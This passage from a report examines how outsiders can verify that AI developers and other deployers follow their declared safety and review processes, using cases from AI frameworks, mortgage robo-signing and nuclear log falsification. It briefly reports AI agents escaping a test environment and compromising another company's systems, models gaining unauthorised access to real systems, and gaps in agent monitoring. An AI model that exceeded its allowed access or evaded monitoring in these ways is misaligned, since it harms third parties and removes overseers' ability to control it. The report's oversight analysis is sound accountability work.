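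OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and that it uses the newer framework to show how its practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) had described the two documents in much the same way when it published the newer one. This explains why the system cards follow the older framework, but not why the tiers are missing. California would presumably compare OpenAI's conduct with the newer framework, because OpenAI designated it for legal compliance.

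When GPT-5.3-Codex came out, the state attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Under that policy, outsiders cannot tell from the office's silence whether it has investigated either complaint.

### A clear limit and an unannounced model

xAI's dispute involved much plainer wording. In August 2025 the company wrote that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%, according to the Midas Project's account of several such cases (Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is, if anything, a greater risk when the model acts on its own, as coding models often do.

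Outsiders could see the limit, the score and the release, so the only open question was whether the limit covered coding models. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just within the limit. A result that close can be falsely reassuring even when the limit is precise, because chance alone could easily move a score by two percentage points on a test of 1,000 questions.

Google's case was harder to judge because outsiders could not tell which model they were using. Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

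When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had done further evaluations and that they confirmed the update was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update. If she is right, people used that model for seven days before Google published an evaluation of it. Google may still have evaluated the model as it had promised, but outsiders could see only that it hadn't published the results.

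### What companies have admitted

Companies sometimes report their own lapses. In October 2024, Anthropic published its first review of whether it had followed its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about where to record changes to some provisional tests. It also found that its models might have performed slightly better in some evaluations if it had used standard techniques. Anthropic concluded that these lapses posed minimal risk, partly because its models were well below the danger thresholds.

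Outsiders would almost never find a delay like this, because they do not know when an evaluation was due or when it ended. The weaker testing could matter more, since it might fail to show that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting both problems, but it chose what to look for and judged how serious the results were.

OpenAI disclosed a more serious gap in 2026, after an accident in which its AI agents broke out of their environment during a cybersecurity test and compromised another company's systems. OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts were again asking whether the safeguards at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute had been in place. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company's monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not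 covered every training run or other use of its models with tools.

OpenAI did not describe this as a breach of its framework, and it may not have been one, because the disputed clause applies to "large-scale internal deployment" and a test may not count as deployment. OpenAI also believes, based on later testing, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. Still, anyone relying on its descriptions of internal monitoring would have struggled to discover how much that monitoring missed.

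### A promise to halt development

In a stricter part of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote in 2025 that if a model reached Critical cyber capability, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level.

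OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August but continued smaller-scale work under stronger isolation and monitoring requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and said the company's safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

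This is fairly good evidence that a framework can influence a company's decisions, because delaying a large training run is expensive. But the incident and the threshold came so close together that outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to the delay, or whether OpenAI fully kept its promise. A strict reader might say that "halt further development" rules out smaller-scale work too. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating, or that it had already specified the controls for the work it allowed. To settle this, outsiders would need to know when OpenAI adopted its Critical standard and which training runs were active before then.

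OpenAI had also said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August, with Astra possibly at that level, it was still describing planned changes to the framework. But OpenAI had only stated an expectation, so it did not break a promise by missing it.

### Changing the promise before it applies

A company can avoid breaking a commitment by changing it first. In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic first applied a stricter security standard known as ASL-3, it revised the standard so that it no longer required protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic published the revision, so outsiders could compare the wording and dates of the two versions, but they could not tell whether its security would have met the old standard.

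OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, the month it released its o3 model, and stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, objects that society could not cope with a highly persuasive model even with warning, and that a company needs to track such risks long before they become serious.

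Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities. He did not think the company had given in.

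Laws that make frameworks binding may have encouraged companies to keep their more detailed promises in other documents. Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 shortly before the law took effect in January 2026. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and says it attaches no binding precautions to its risk tiers. OpenAI did something similar in May. Its governance framework omits the clause on misalignment safeguards that caused the dispute in February, and promises only "appropriate safety mitigations". The clause remained in the 2025 Preparedness Framework, but it is less clear that California could enforce it there.

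OpenAI gives a reasonable explanation for having two documents. It designed the newer one to meet the basic requirements of several laws, and it wants to be free to go beyond them and to revise its own methods as the science improves. A company that faced a fine for every missed detail might well write fewer details. But under this arrangement, officials may be unable to enforce the promises from which outsiders can learn the most about what a company will do.

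Karnofsky's account also suggests looking for problems in how companies decide whether a model has reached a threshold in the commitments that remain. When reaching a threshold would trigger an expensive delay, a company can avoid the delay without changing its framework if it decides that its model has not reached the threshold. OpenAI made this kind of decision when it judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The judgement may have been correct, but OpenAI made it without a robust test, and outsiders could not see the model's internal evaluations or the discussion that led to it.

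## What evidence would show that a declared process was broken?

The best evidence that a deployer broke its declared process is usually a conflict between two records that nobody could easily have altered together, such as a signed inspection log and data from the door-access system. A single record is seldom conclusive, because honest organisations also lose files, set clocks wrongly and let colleagues sign for each other.

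### Five ways a step can fail

| Failure | Evidence that would show it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody did the step | A missing record, or door or login data showing that nobody went in | The record existed and someone lost it |
| The wrong person did it | Licences, job histories and login records | A qualified colleague did the work and someone else signed |
| It came too late | A review dated after the decision took effect | Two computers set to different times, or paper notes typed up later |
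| The reviewer lacked the information | Files she never opened, or a workload that left no time to read them | She read a printed copy, or the case needed only a quick check |
| The reviewer could not change the result | Penalties for disagreeing, or decisions that almost never change | The software is accurate, or managers were punishing poor work |

Suppose an insurer's review system shows that a physician approved a denial at 3:10 p.m., but the letter to the patient went out at 2:40. The physician may have signed after the decision took effect, or the review system's clock may be an hour fast. A fast clock would shift every review by the same hour, including those that nobody disputes. If only the denials from one busy Friday are out of order, a fast clock can't explain it.

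The explanation that a physician worked from a printed copy is also easy to test. Somebody must have opened the file to print it, so the system should show that person's login shortly before the review.

### The rooms that nobody entered

On 1 March 1992, a shift superintendent at the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire compared an operator's inspection log with the security department's card-key records. The operator had written "SAT", for satisfactory, beside areas that he had not entered, according to those records. *Falsification of Plant Records* (1992), a notice from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the checks that followed at other plants. Several operators at Millstone had logged rounds that they had not completed, and Oyster Creek found false entries in the same way. Haddam Neck had found no discrepancies by the time of the notice.

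The NRC then had its inspectors look into this problem nationwide. *Verification of Plant Records (Generic Letter 93-03)* (1993) reports that at about 30 sites, at least one log entry conflicted with the door data. That number isn't a reliable measure of how common the practice was, because plants differed in how many doors had card readers, and some checked many more entries after finding a false one.

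The operators had signed every log, so the logs alone would have looked perfect. The door data were useful because the security department collected them for another purpose and the operators had no control over them. Such data are much more useful for disproving an inspection than for proving one, since an operator can enter a room without looking at anything.

A missing entry in an insurer's review log does not prove that a physician skipped the review, because the log can also lose entries for genuine reviews. Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials in a year and its physicians skip the review for 200 of them, so those denials have no log entry. The log also loses 5% of the entries for the other 9,800, which adds 490 denials without an entry. Of the 690 denials without an entry, only 200, or 29%, went unreviewed.

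Suppose the hospitals keep their own list of who opened their patients' records, and that list also misses 5% of genuine reviews. If the two systems lose entries independently, only about 25 of the reviewed denials will be missing from both records, along with all 200 of the skipped ones. A denial missing from both then has an 89% chance of having gone unreviewed. But if both systems ran on one server, a single crash could erase the same entries from each, and the second record would add very little evidence.

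Some of the nuclear operators had partial excuses. Several plants found operators who thought a signature meant only that somebody had done the round, not necessarily the person who signed. At one plant, managers had scheduled more rounds than anyone could reasonably complete, partly because operators had to keep changing in and out of protective clothing. The plant still broke its process, but the fault lay mainly with the managers.

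The NRC also heard from several plants that operators who had to do two rounds in a shift were generally rigorous on the first and much less formal on the second. An auditor who watched only the first round would have missed the difference. Anyone who samples an insurer's reviews should likewise include some from the end of the day.

Electronic logs did not prevent false entries. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, at least 13 operators entered data in an electronic log in 2016 for rounds they had not completed, and the NRC proposed a $145,000 penalty. It found no safety consequences, according to Utility Dive, so the process was broken apparently without harming anyone. The agency's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* describes a $150,000 penalty it proposed in 2021 for the owner of Florida's Turkey Point plant, where three mechanics had falsified inspection and maintenance records for a safety-related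 valve.

### Seventy-two seconds per affidavit

In 23 American states and other jurisdictions, lenders had to go to court to foreclose on a home. The mortgage servicer, which collects the borrower's payments, often supported its case with an affidavit in which an employee swore that she had reviewed the account and personally knew how much the borrower owed. Judges routinely decided these cases without a trial, so they relied heavily on the employee having read the file.

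The leader of Ally Financial's foreclosure team testified in 2009 and 2010 that he signed 400 affidavits a day, and up to 10,000 a month, without reviewing the documents behind them. In an eight-hour day, he would have had at most 72 seconds for each. He also said that notaries, whose job is to witness signatures, commonly stamped his affidavits a day after he signed them. The practice became known as robo-signing. His testimony appears in *Ally Financial, Incorporated Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), by the inspector general of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD OIG).

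*A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012) describes similar problems that the same office found at four other large servicers. Wells Fargo employees signed hundreds of affidavits a day, and most checked only that their own names were typed correctly. Some held the title "vice president of loan documentation", and their only duty as vice president was to sign. An outsider who saw the title on an affidavit would probably have assumed that a senior banker had examined the debt.

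Workload figures can expose this kind of failure without anyone opening a file, as they did with Cigna's 1.2 seconds per denial. Mortgage News Daily's *OIG Audit* describes a signer who spent up to two hours a day on this work, at two to three minutes per document, which would allow at most 60 documents a day. But a shipping log at Bank of America showed that one manager had signed 67,908 documents in two years, or about 136 per working day. At two minutes each, she would have needed four and a half hours a day. Many of the documents may have required only a signature, so an investigator would have to check what they were.

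According to Federal Reserve testimony to the House Financial Services Committee, the servicers' internal audits and self-assessments had missed specific weaknesses. Three banking regulators, the Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS, examined 14 servicers for their *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011). They found that servicers lacked records showing how the amounts sworn to in affidavits matched their accounts when the employees signed. The regulators based their conclusions about the affidavits mainly on staff interviews and on new self-assessments that the servicers made after the problem became public.

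Servicers sometimes lacked records that they had once held. When HUD OIG checked 36 affidavits from JPMorgan Chase, the bank could support the sworn debt in only four. Its foreclosure software had overwritten the account histories, so the principal and interest showed as zero. The overwriting explains the missing support, but not the errors in three of the four affidavits that could be checked.

Most of the borrowers probably owed the money. In the files that the three regulators examined, borrowers were seriously behind on their payments and servicers had the documents they needed to foreclose. But the regulators found a limited number of foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, including some where the borrower had legal protection as a member of the armed forces, had just filed for bankruptcy or was keeping up with a trial plan for lower payments. A signer who read the file might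 have noticed some of these cases. Robo-signing therefore broke the promised process on a huge scale, but regulators found far fewer wrongful foreclosures.

### Could the reviewer have said no?

A nominal review is harder to detect than a skipped one, because the right person may have opened the right file at the right time. A useful test, from *Meaningful human involvement* by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, is whether a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it". In earlier guidance, from 2019, the regulator also said that reviewers should not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation.

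In a March 2026 report that drew on more than 30 employers, the ICO applied its test to software that scores job applicants, according to A&O Shearman. Most of the employers thought their hiring managers made the decisions, but the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at applicants with low scores. In its main example, a manager reads the applications that the software marks green and glances at the red ones before rejecting them, so only the successful applicants get a real review.

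An average review time can hide how little attention some applications got. Suppose a manager spends five minutes on each of 100 applications she accepts and two seconds on each of 900 she rejects. Her average is about 32 seconds, which is short, but an outsider couldn't tell from it that 90% of the applicants got almost no attention. The outsider should ask for separate times for acceptances and rejections.

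If reviewers almost never change the software's recommendations, that is suspicious only if the software makes mistakes. Suppose an insurer's physicians review 10,000 recommendations and change only ten. An auditor then rechecks a random sample and estimates that the software is wrong 5% of the time, or in about 500 of those cases. The physicians therefore corrected at most ten of the 500 mistakes, or 2%. The software's accuracy can't explain why they changed so few recommendations, but they may have been free to disagree and not bothered.

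How managers treat staff helps to show whether a declared process was broken. If an insurer says that it disciplined a physician for poor work and not for disagreeing with the software, an investigator could check how it treated physicians who agreed with the software and turned out to be wrong. If the insurer disciplined only physicians who overruled the software, including those who were right, it was penalising disagreement.

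Production targets and employee complaints can also be evidence that a process was broken. A Bank of America notary told investigators that the bank expected 75 to 80 documents an hour and evaluated him on whether he met the target. That allows about 45 seconds per document, which might be enough to watch somebody sign but not to do much else. Two employees testified that they had raised concerns about the notary process and that managers had told them to continue. One of the managers said she did not recall any such concerns.

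A change in results after a company starts using a tool can be evidence of the same failure, which is why the judge in the UnitedHealth case ordered the company to produce records from before it used its software. The main difficulty is that other things may have changed at the same time. Suppose an insurer introduces a tool in Ohio in January and in Texas in July. If denials rise in each state in the month it gets the tool, a new national rule cannot easily explain both increases. The tool must then have affected the decisions, but physicians could still be making them, perhaps agreeing with the tool more often because it gives them better information.

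### What a clean sample proves

An outsider who suspects that reviews are missing can ask for a random sample of the records. If she checks 300 and finds none missing, she can be 95% confident that the true rate of missing records is below about 1%, by the same calculation as for the 300 rechecked denials earlier. If she found one missing, the limit would rise to about 1.6%. Even a rate just under 1% would mean nearly 100 unrecorded reviews among 10,000 denials. If the insurer skipped only 20 of those 10,000 reviews, all on one afternoon, a random sample of 300 would miss every one of them more than half the time.

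The calculation assumes that she chooses at random from a complete list of decisions. If the insurer supplies the list, it can leave off the cases it never reviewed. HUD OIG avoided this problem at Ally by drawing its sample from HUD's own data on processed insurance claims. A hospital could similarly draw a sample from its own list of refused bills.

The calculation also assumes that she gets every file she asks for. HUD OIG asked Ally for 113 files and received 96 after two subpoenas. If an auditor in that position found nothing wrong in the 96 and ignored the other 17, she could report that the failure rate was probably below about 3%. But if the company had held back those 17 because they were all failures, the failure rate among the 113 files would be 15%. The safest approach is to count any file a company won't hand over as a failure until the company gives a good reason.

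Investigators who pick cases because they suspect trouble cannot use those cases to estimate how common the trouble is. The Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS picked some of their roughly 2,800 foreclosure files because borrowers had complained or because an area had many foreclosures, and chose the rest using their own judgement. This was a sensible way to look for problems, but the regulators acknowledged that they could not use the sample to estimate how many foreclosures should have been stopped.

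Finally, the records must be genuine, which some of the signed logs at Seabrook were not.

### Five planted errors

A more direct test is to put known errors in front of the reviewers. Suppose the people running the test create five fictional claims that the insurer's software recommends refusing, although the first page of each medical record clearly shows that the policy covers the treatment. If physicians who really read the files catch such an error 80% of the time, each one has a 20% chance of getting past them. The chance that all five get past is

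0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 0.03%

Even if the physicians caught one of the five, the result would be suspicious, because genuine reviewers would catch one or none less than 0.7% of the time.

The 0.03% is the chance of this result if the reviews are genuine, not the chance that the reviews are genuine. Suppose an outsider began 95% sure that the physicians were reading the files, and thought that a nominal review would let every error through. After all five errors got through, she should be only about 0.6% sure that the physicians were reading the files.

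The result depends heavily on the 80% figure, which needs evidence. Independent physicians could provide it by reviewing the same five claims with enough time and the full records. If they caught only half of the errors, genuine reviewers would miss all five about 3% of the time, and the test would be much less conclusive.

It also assumes that the five results are independent. If the insurer's screen leaves out the first page of the record, even a careful physician will miss all five errors for the same reason. That is a different failure, because the physician lacked the information she needed. Planting several kinds of error and sending them to different physicians on different days makes a shared cause less likely. The physicians also must not know which claims are planted, or they will read those carefully and skim the rest.

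Passing the test does not show that the physicians review real claims carefully. They may catch an obvious error on the first page and miss a subtle one on page 40, and an outsider cannot tell how much thought went into any particular file. An outsider can therefore sometimes prove that a deployer broke a promise of "careful review", but can hardly ever prove that the deployer kept it.

### When the records are gone

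American courts can treat a missing entry as evidence that an event did not happen, if the organisation regularly recorded such events and nothing suggests its records are untrustworthy. If an insurer logs every review but has no entry for one patient, she can use the gap to argue that nobody reviewed her claim. The gap is much weaker evidence if the insurer logs only some reviews.

The pattern of missing records can also rule out an innocent loss. Suppose an insurer has lost 1% of its review records, and three patients who are suing it all find that theirs are gone. If the losses were random and unrelated, the chance of that would be one in a million. The chance would be far higher if all three reviews took place in one office during the same computer failure, so the insurer should be allowed to show that this happened.

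Courts are harsher when someone destroys evidence on purpose. In *Armory v. Delamirie*, an English case from 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not return them. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

US federal courts have a rule for electronic records that a party should have kept for a lawsuit it faced or could foresee. The rule applies if the party lost a record because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss puts the other side at a disadvantage, the judge can take measures to make up for it, such as letting the jury hear about the missing record. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the record was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party meant to keep the other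 side from using it. An insurer that routinely deletes its review logs after 90 days, before anyone has complained, will usually not face this presumption.

This can change when the law requires a company to keep the records. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), workers claimed unpaid wages from an employer that had not kept accurate records of their hours. The US Supreme Court let them prove their hours by reasonable inference, and the employer then had to produce better evidence or accept their estimate. Otherwise, the employer would have benefited from its own poor records. A patient could make a similar argument if a law or contract required her insurer to record its reviews.

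Uber's dispute with some of its drivers shows that a case can depend on whether the court asks the company for evidence of human review. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, and European data protection law restricts important decisions that a computer makes alone. In 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted Uber's explanation that two employees had to agree on each closure, according to WageIndicator's *UBER BV / Uber drivers (deactivation of drivers' accounts)*.

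The appeal court overturned that finding in 2023. It held that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (Fountain Court Chambers). Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, so the court found "insufficient evidence of actual human intervention" (ruling quoted in the AI Incident Database). The court also had no examples of Uber's risk team talking to a driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently (WageIndicator, *Uber / Drivers*).

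In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million, partly for unlawful automated decisions, according to the European Data Protection Board. CNIL, its French counterpart, cites a "complete absence of human intervention" in account closures over suspected fraud and low customer ratings. Uber disputes part of this, saying it never automated a permanent closure, according to a report carried by Euronext. The incidents date from 2018 to 2022, so Uber would need records several years old to show that a person had looked at each driver's case.

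## How can outsiders check a process they cannot watch?

Outsiders can send someone in to watch for them, or they can have the deployer keep records that it cannot change later without detection. That person can judge whether a review was real, but usually sees only what the deployer agrees to show. Technical methods of securing records require less trust in the deployer, but they can't show whether a record was true when it was made.

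### What a compliance review involves

In a compliance review, an independent party examines whether a company followed its own safety framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough to control the risk. A company that faithfully follows a poor framework could pass the first and fail the second.

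Homewood and colleagues describe three versions of a compliance review. These are the cheapest and the most thorough.

| Question | Minimalist | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm with experts in the relevant risks |
| What do they see? | Documents on how the company intends to govern itself | Those documents, internal reports, staff interviews and technical systems |
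| How do they judge? | Against the framework as written | Against a detailed list of controls drawn from the framework |
| Who reads the result? | The public learns only that a review took place | The public gets a summary, and key stakeholders get the details privately |
| What happens after a failure? | The company delays nothing | The company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas |
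| How often? | At no fixed interval | Every 12 months |

In the middle version, an accounting firm works with an evaluation firm, interviews staff, uses a shorter list of controls and publishes the overall result.

Outsiders would have learned little about the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex from a minimalist review. The reviewer could have confirmed that OpenAI had a Safety Advisory Group, but not whether the group had good evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy. A detailed list of controls might have helped as much as deeper access. A reviewer has to ask when the disputed clause applies before she can turn it into an item to mark as met or not met. That question might have led OpenAI to settle the autonomy condition before the release rather than after a complaint.

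Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance, partly because research on other audits has found that employees perform better when they expect to be audited. Something similar happened at Anthropic, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). The company had searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems, and it reported three in July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

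### Employee-like access

Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company procedures that model tests don't reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every use of a model.

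In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the company's arrangement on 15 October and compared it to bank regulators stationing examiners inside large banks. Six METR employees received company equipment, office space and the use of internal tools, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also reports.

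A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has its own agreement. Transluce, a nonprofit, published many of the terms of its agreement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will stay for four months.

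| | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk staff use | A set scope for each assessor. Transluce gets a handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts for six weeks |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Apollo Research may talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
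| Power over reports | Anthropic cannot veto a report, but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

Transluce itself wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list.

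Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not met its chief executive's pledge. He thinks it has plausibly met its commitment under the White House accord. That commitment was vaguer and so easier to keep, since companies pledged only to partner with independent auditors or evaluators.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could matter more than the missing Slack messages. The clause in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute concerned how OpenAI's own staff use a model, and a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, which can stop a release. The committee can therefore act on a problem the public never hears about, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

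Transluce also kept the right to report what access it requested and which requests OpenAI refused. Readers can use a list of refusals to see which conclusions rest on incomplete evidence, though a refusal doesn't prove that OpenAI has something to hide.

### A verdict without the evidence

METR's first long assignment inside Anthropic showed how much a company can withhold even without a veto. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move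 faster.

METR was free to state its main conclusions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

A British parliamentary committee asked for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that the need to keep something from competitors does not justify keeping it from a committee that can read it in private. Homewood and colleagues similarly suggest disclosing different amounts to different readers.

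Redactions can also be harmless. METR (2026) examined five redactions in an earlier Anthropic risk report. It thought the label on one was too narrow, but judged that publishing the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic, and that the public would not have learned much more about the risk. An evaluator who has read the redacted text can make that judgement for people who haven't, as long as the company lets her announce it.

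### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

METR's staff also reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, misalignment in its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal report, under terms agreed before the new access began. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

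The reviewers thought Anthropic's risk assessment was probably right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

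A reviewer who checked only the conclusion could have written "low risk, agreed" and stopped. The method matters too, because a "low" report is weaker evidence when the company's methods often report "low" for high risks. Suppose an outsider starts out 80% sure that the risk is low, and the methods report "low" in 95% of low-risk cases and 80% of high-risk cases. A "low" report should raise her confidence only to about 83%. If the methods reported "low" in just 10% of high-risk cases, the same report should raise it to about 97%.

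METR's reason for agreeing may also stop applying, because each new generation of models is more capable. If the safeguards and tests stay the same, Anthropic could follow the same process next year and reach the same conclusion when it is no longer true.

METR tested an argument more than it checked whether Anthropic had followed a declared process. The section it reviewed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists mostly of claims about the models and the measures meant to contain them, with about a page on Anthropic's review of a model before using it internally. In a compliance review, METR would have started with that page and checked whether the internal review took place on time, what the reviewers saw, and whether they could have stopped the model's use.

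A second METR review shows that a company can judge a risk correctly and still miss a step. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public may not have been able to tell, because only someone with both the public and private versions of Anthropic's report could have noticed that they differed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said that AI had not yet sped up the company's research "by a factor of 2", while the private version said it was plausible that the overall figure exceeded two.

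### Secrecy, cost and independence

Companies reasonably worry that letting reviewers in will weaken their security. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. METR's *Updates* records that attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company can reduce the risk by having reviewers read documents in a supervised room and by logging which files they open. Reviewers can also improve security. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

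The cost of a review includes managers' and lawyers' time as well as fees. Some of this cost doesn't shrink with the size of the company, so Homewood and colleagues warn that small AI companies may be unable to afford a review. A deployer with a simpler promise can pay much less. If an insurer's auditor spent half an hour rechecking each of 300 denials, the work would take 150 hours and cost $36,000 at the $240 an hour used earlier for a physician's time. The insurer spends $400,000 a year on the reviews themselves.

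Making reviewers independent is harder. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported pollution more honestly when researchers assigned them at random, paid them from a common fund and checked their work. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models, and it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to mid-August 2026. But Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, and points out that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, that METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees, and that it has too few people. The eleven-week study used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff.

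Gyges is right that a bank examiner has legal powers that METR lacks. Evaluators without such powers can still publish embarrassing findings, as METR did, but a company can choose which evaluators to admit next time. Anthropic declined to submit a new model to a British AI safety institute in September 2026, according to Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

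Money may become a larger problem as commercial firms enter the field. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluators. AI companies could follow the Gujarat design by paying into a common fund, with a public body assigning the reviewers and having a second team repeat some of their work.

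### Employees who report a breach

An employee may know about a broken promise without any special access. The supervisor who watched a physician approve forty denials without reading them could tell a regulator what she saw. She may also be more willing to talk to an outside reviewer than to her own managers, as Homewood and colleagues note. That benefit shrinks if the company has to approve the conversation first, because she must then identify herself to the people she wants to complain about.

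California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most capable models from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and some people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep the employee who made the report informed about the investigation.

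The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. A safety tester who reports a skipped test is probably covered, but a sales engineer who learns about it from a customer call probably isn't, nor is an outside contractor. California's general whistleblower law might give the engineer some protection if she tells officials about a suspected violation. She would have less if she reported a serious danger that broke no law, or if she went to a journalist. SB 53 wouldn't protect the supervisor at the insurer, because her employer doesn't develop such models.

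Even a protected employee can be hard to believe if the company's records contradict her. Her account is much more useful if the company could not have rewritten those records after she complained.

### How to lock a log

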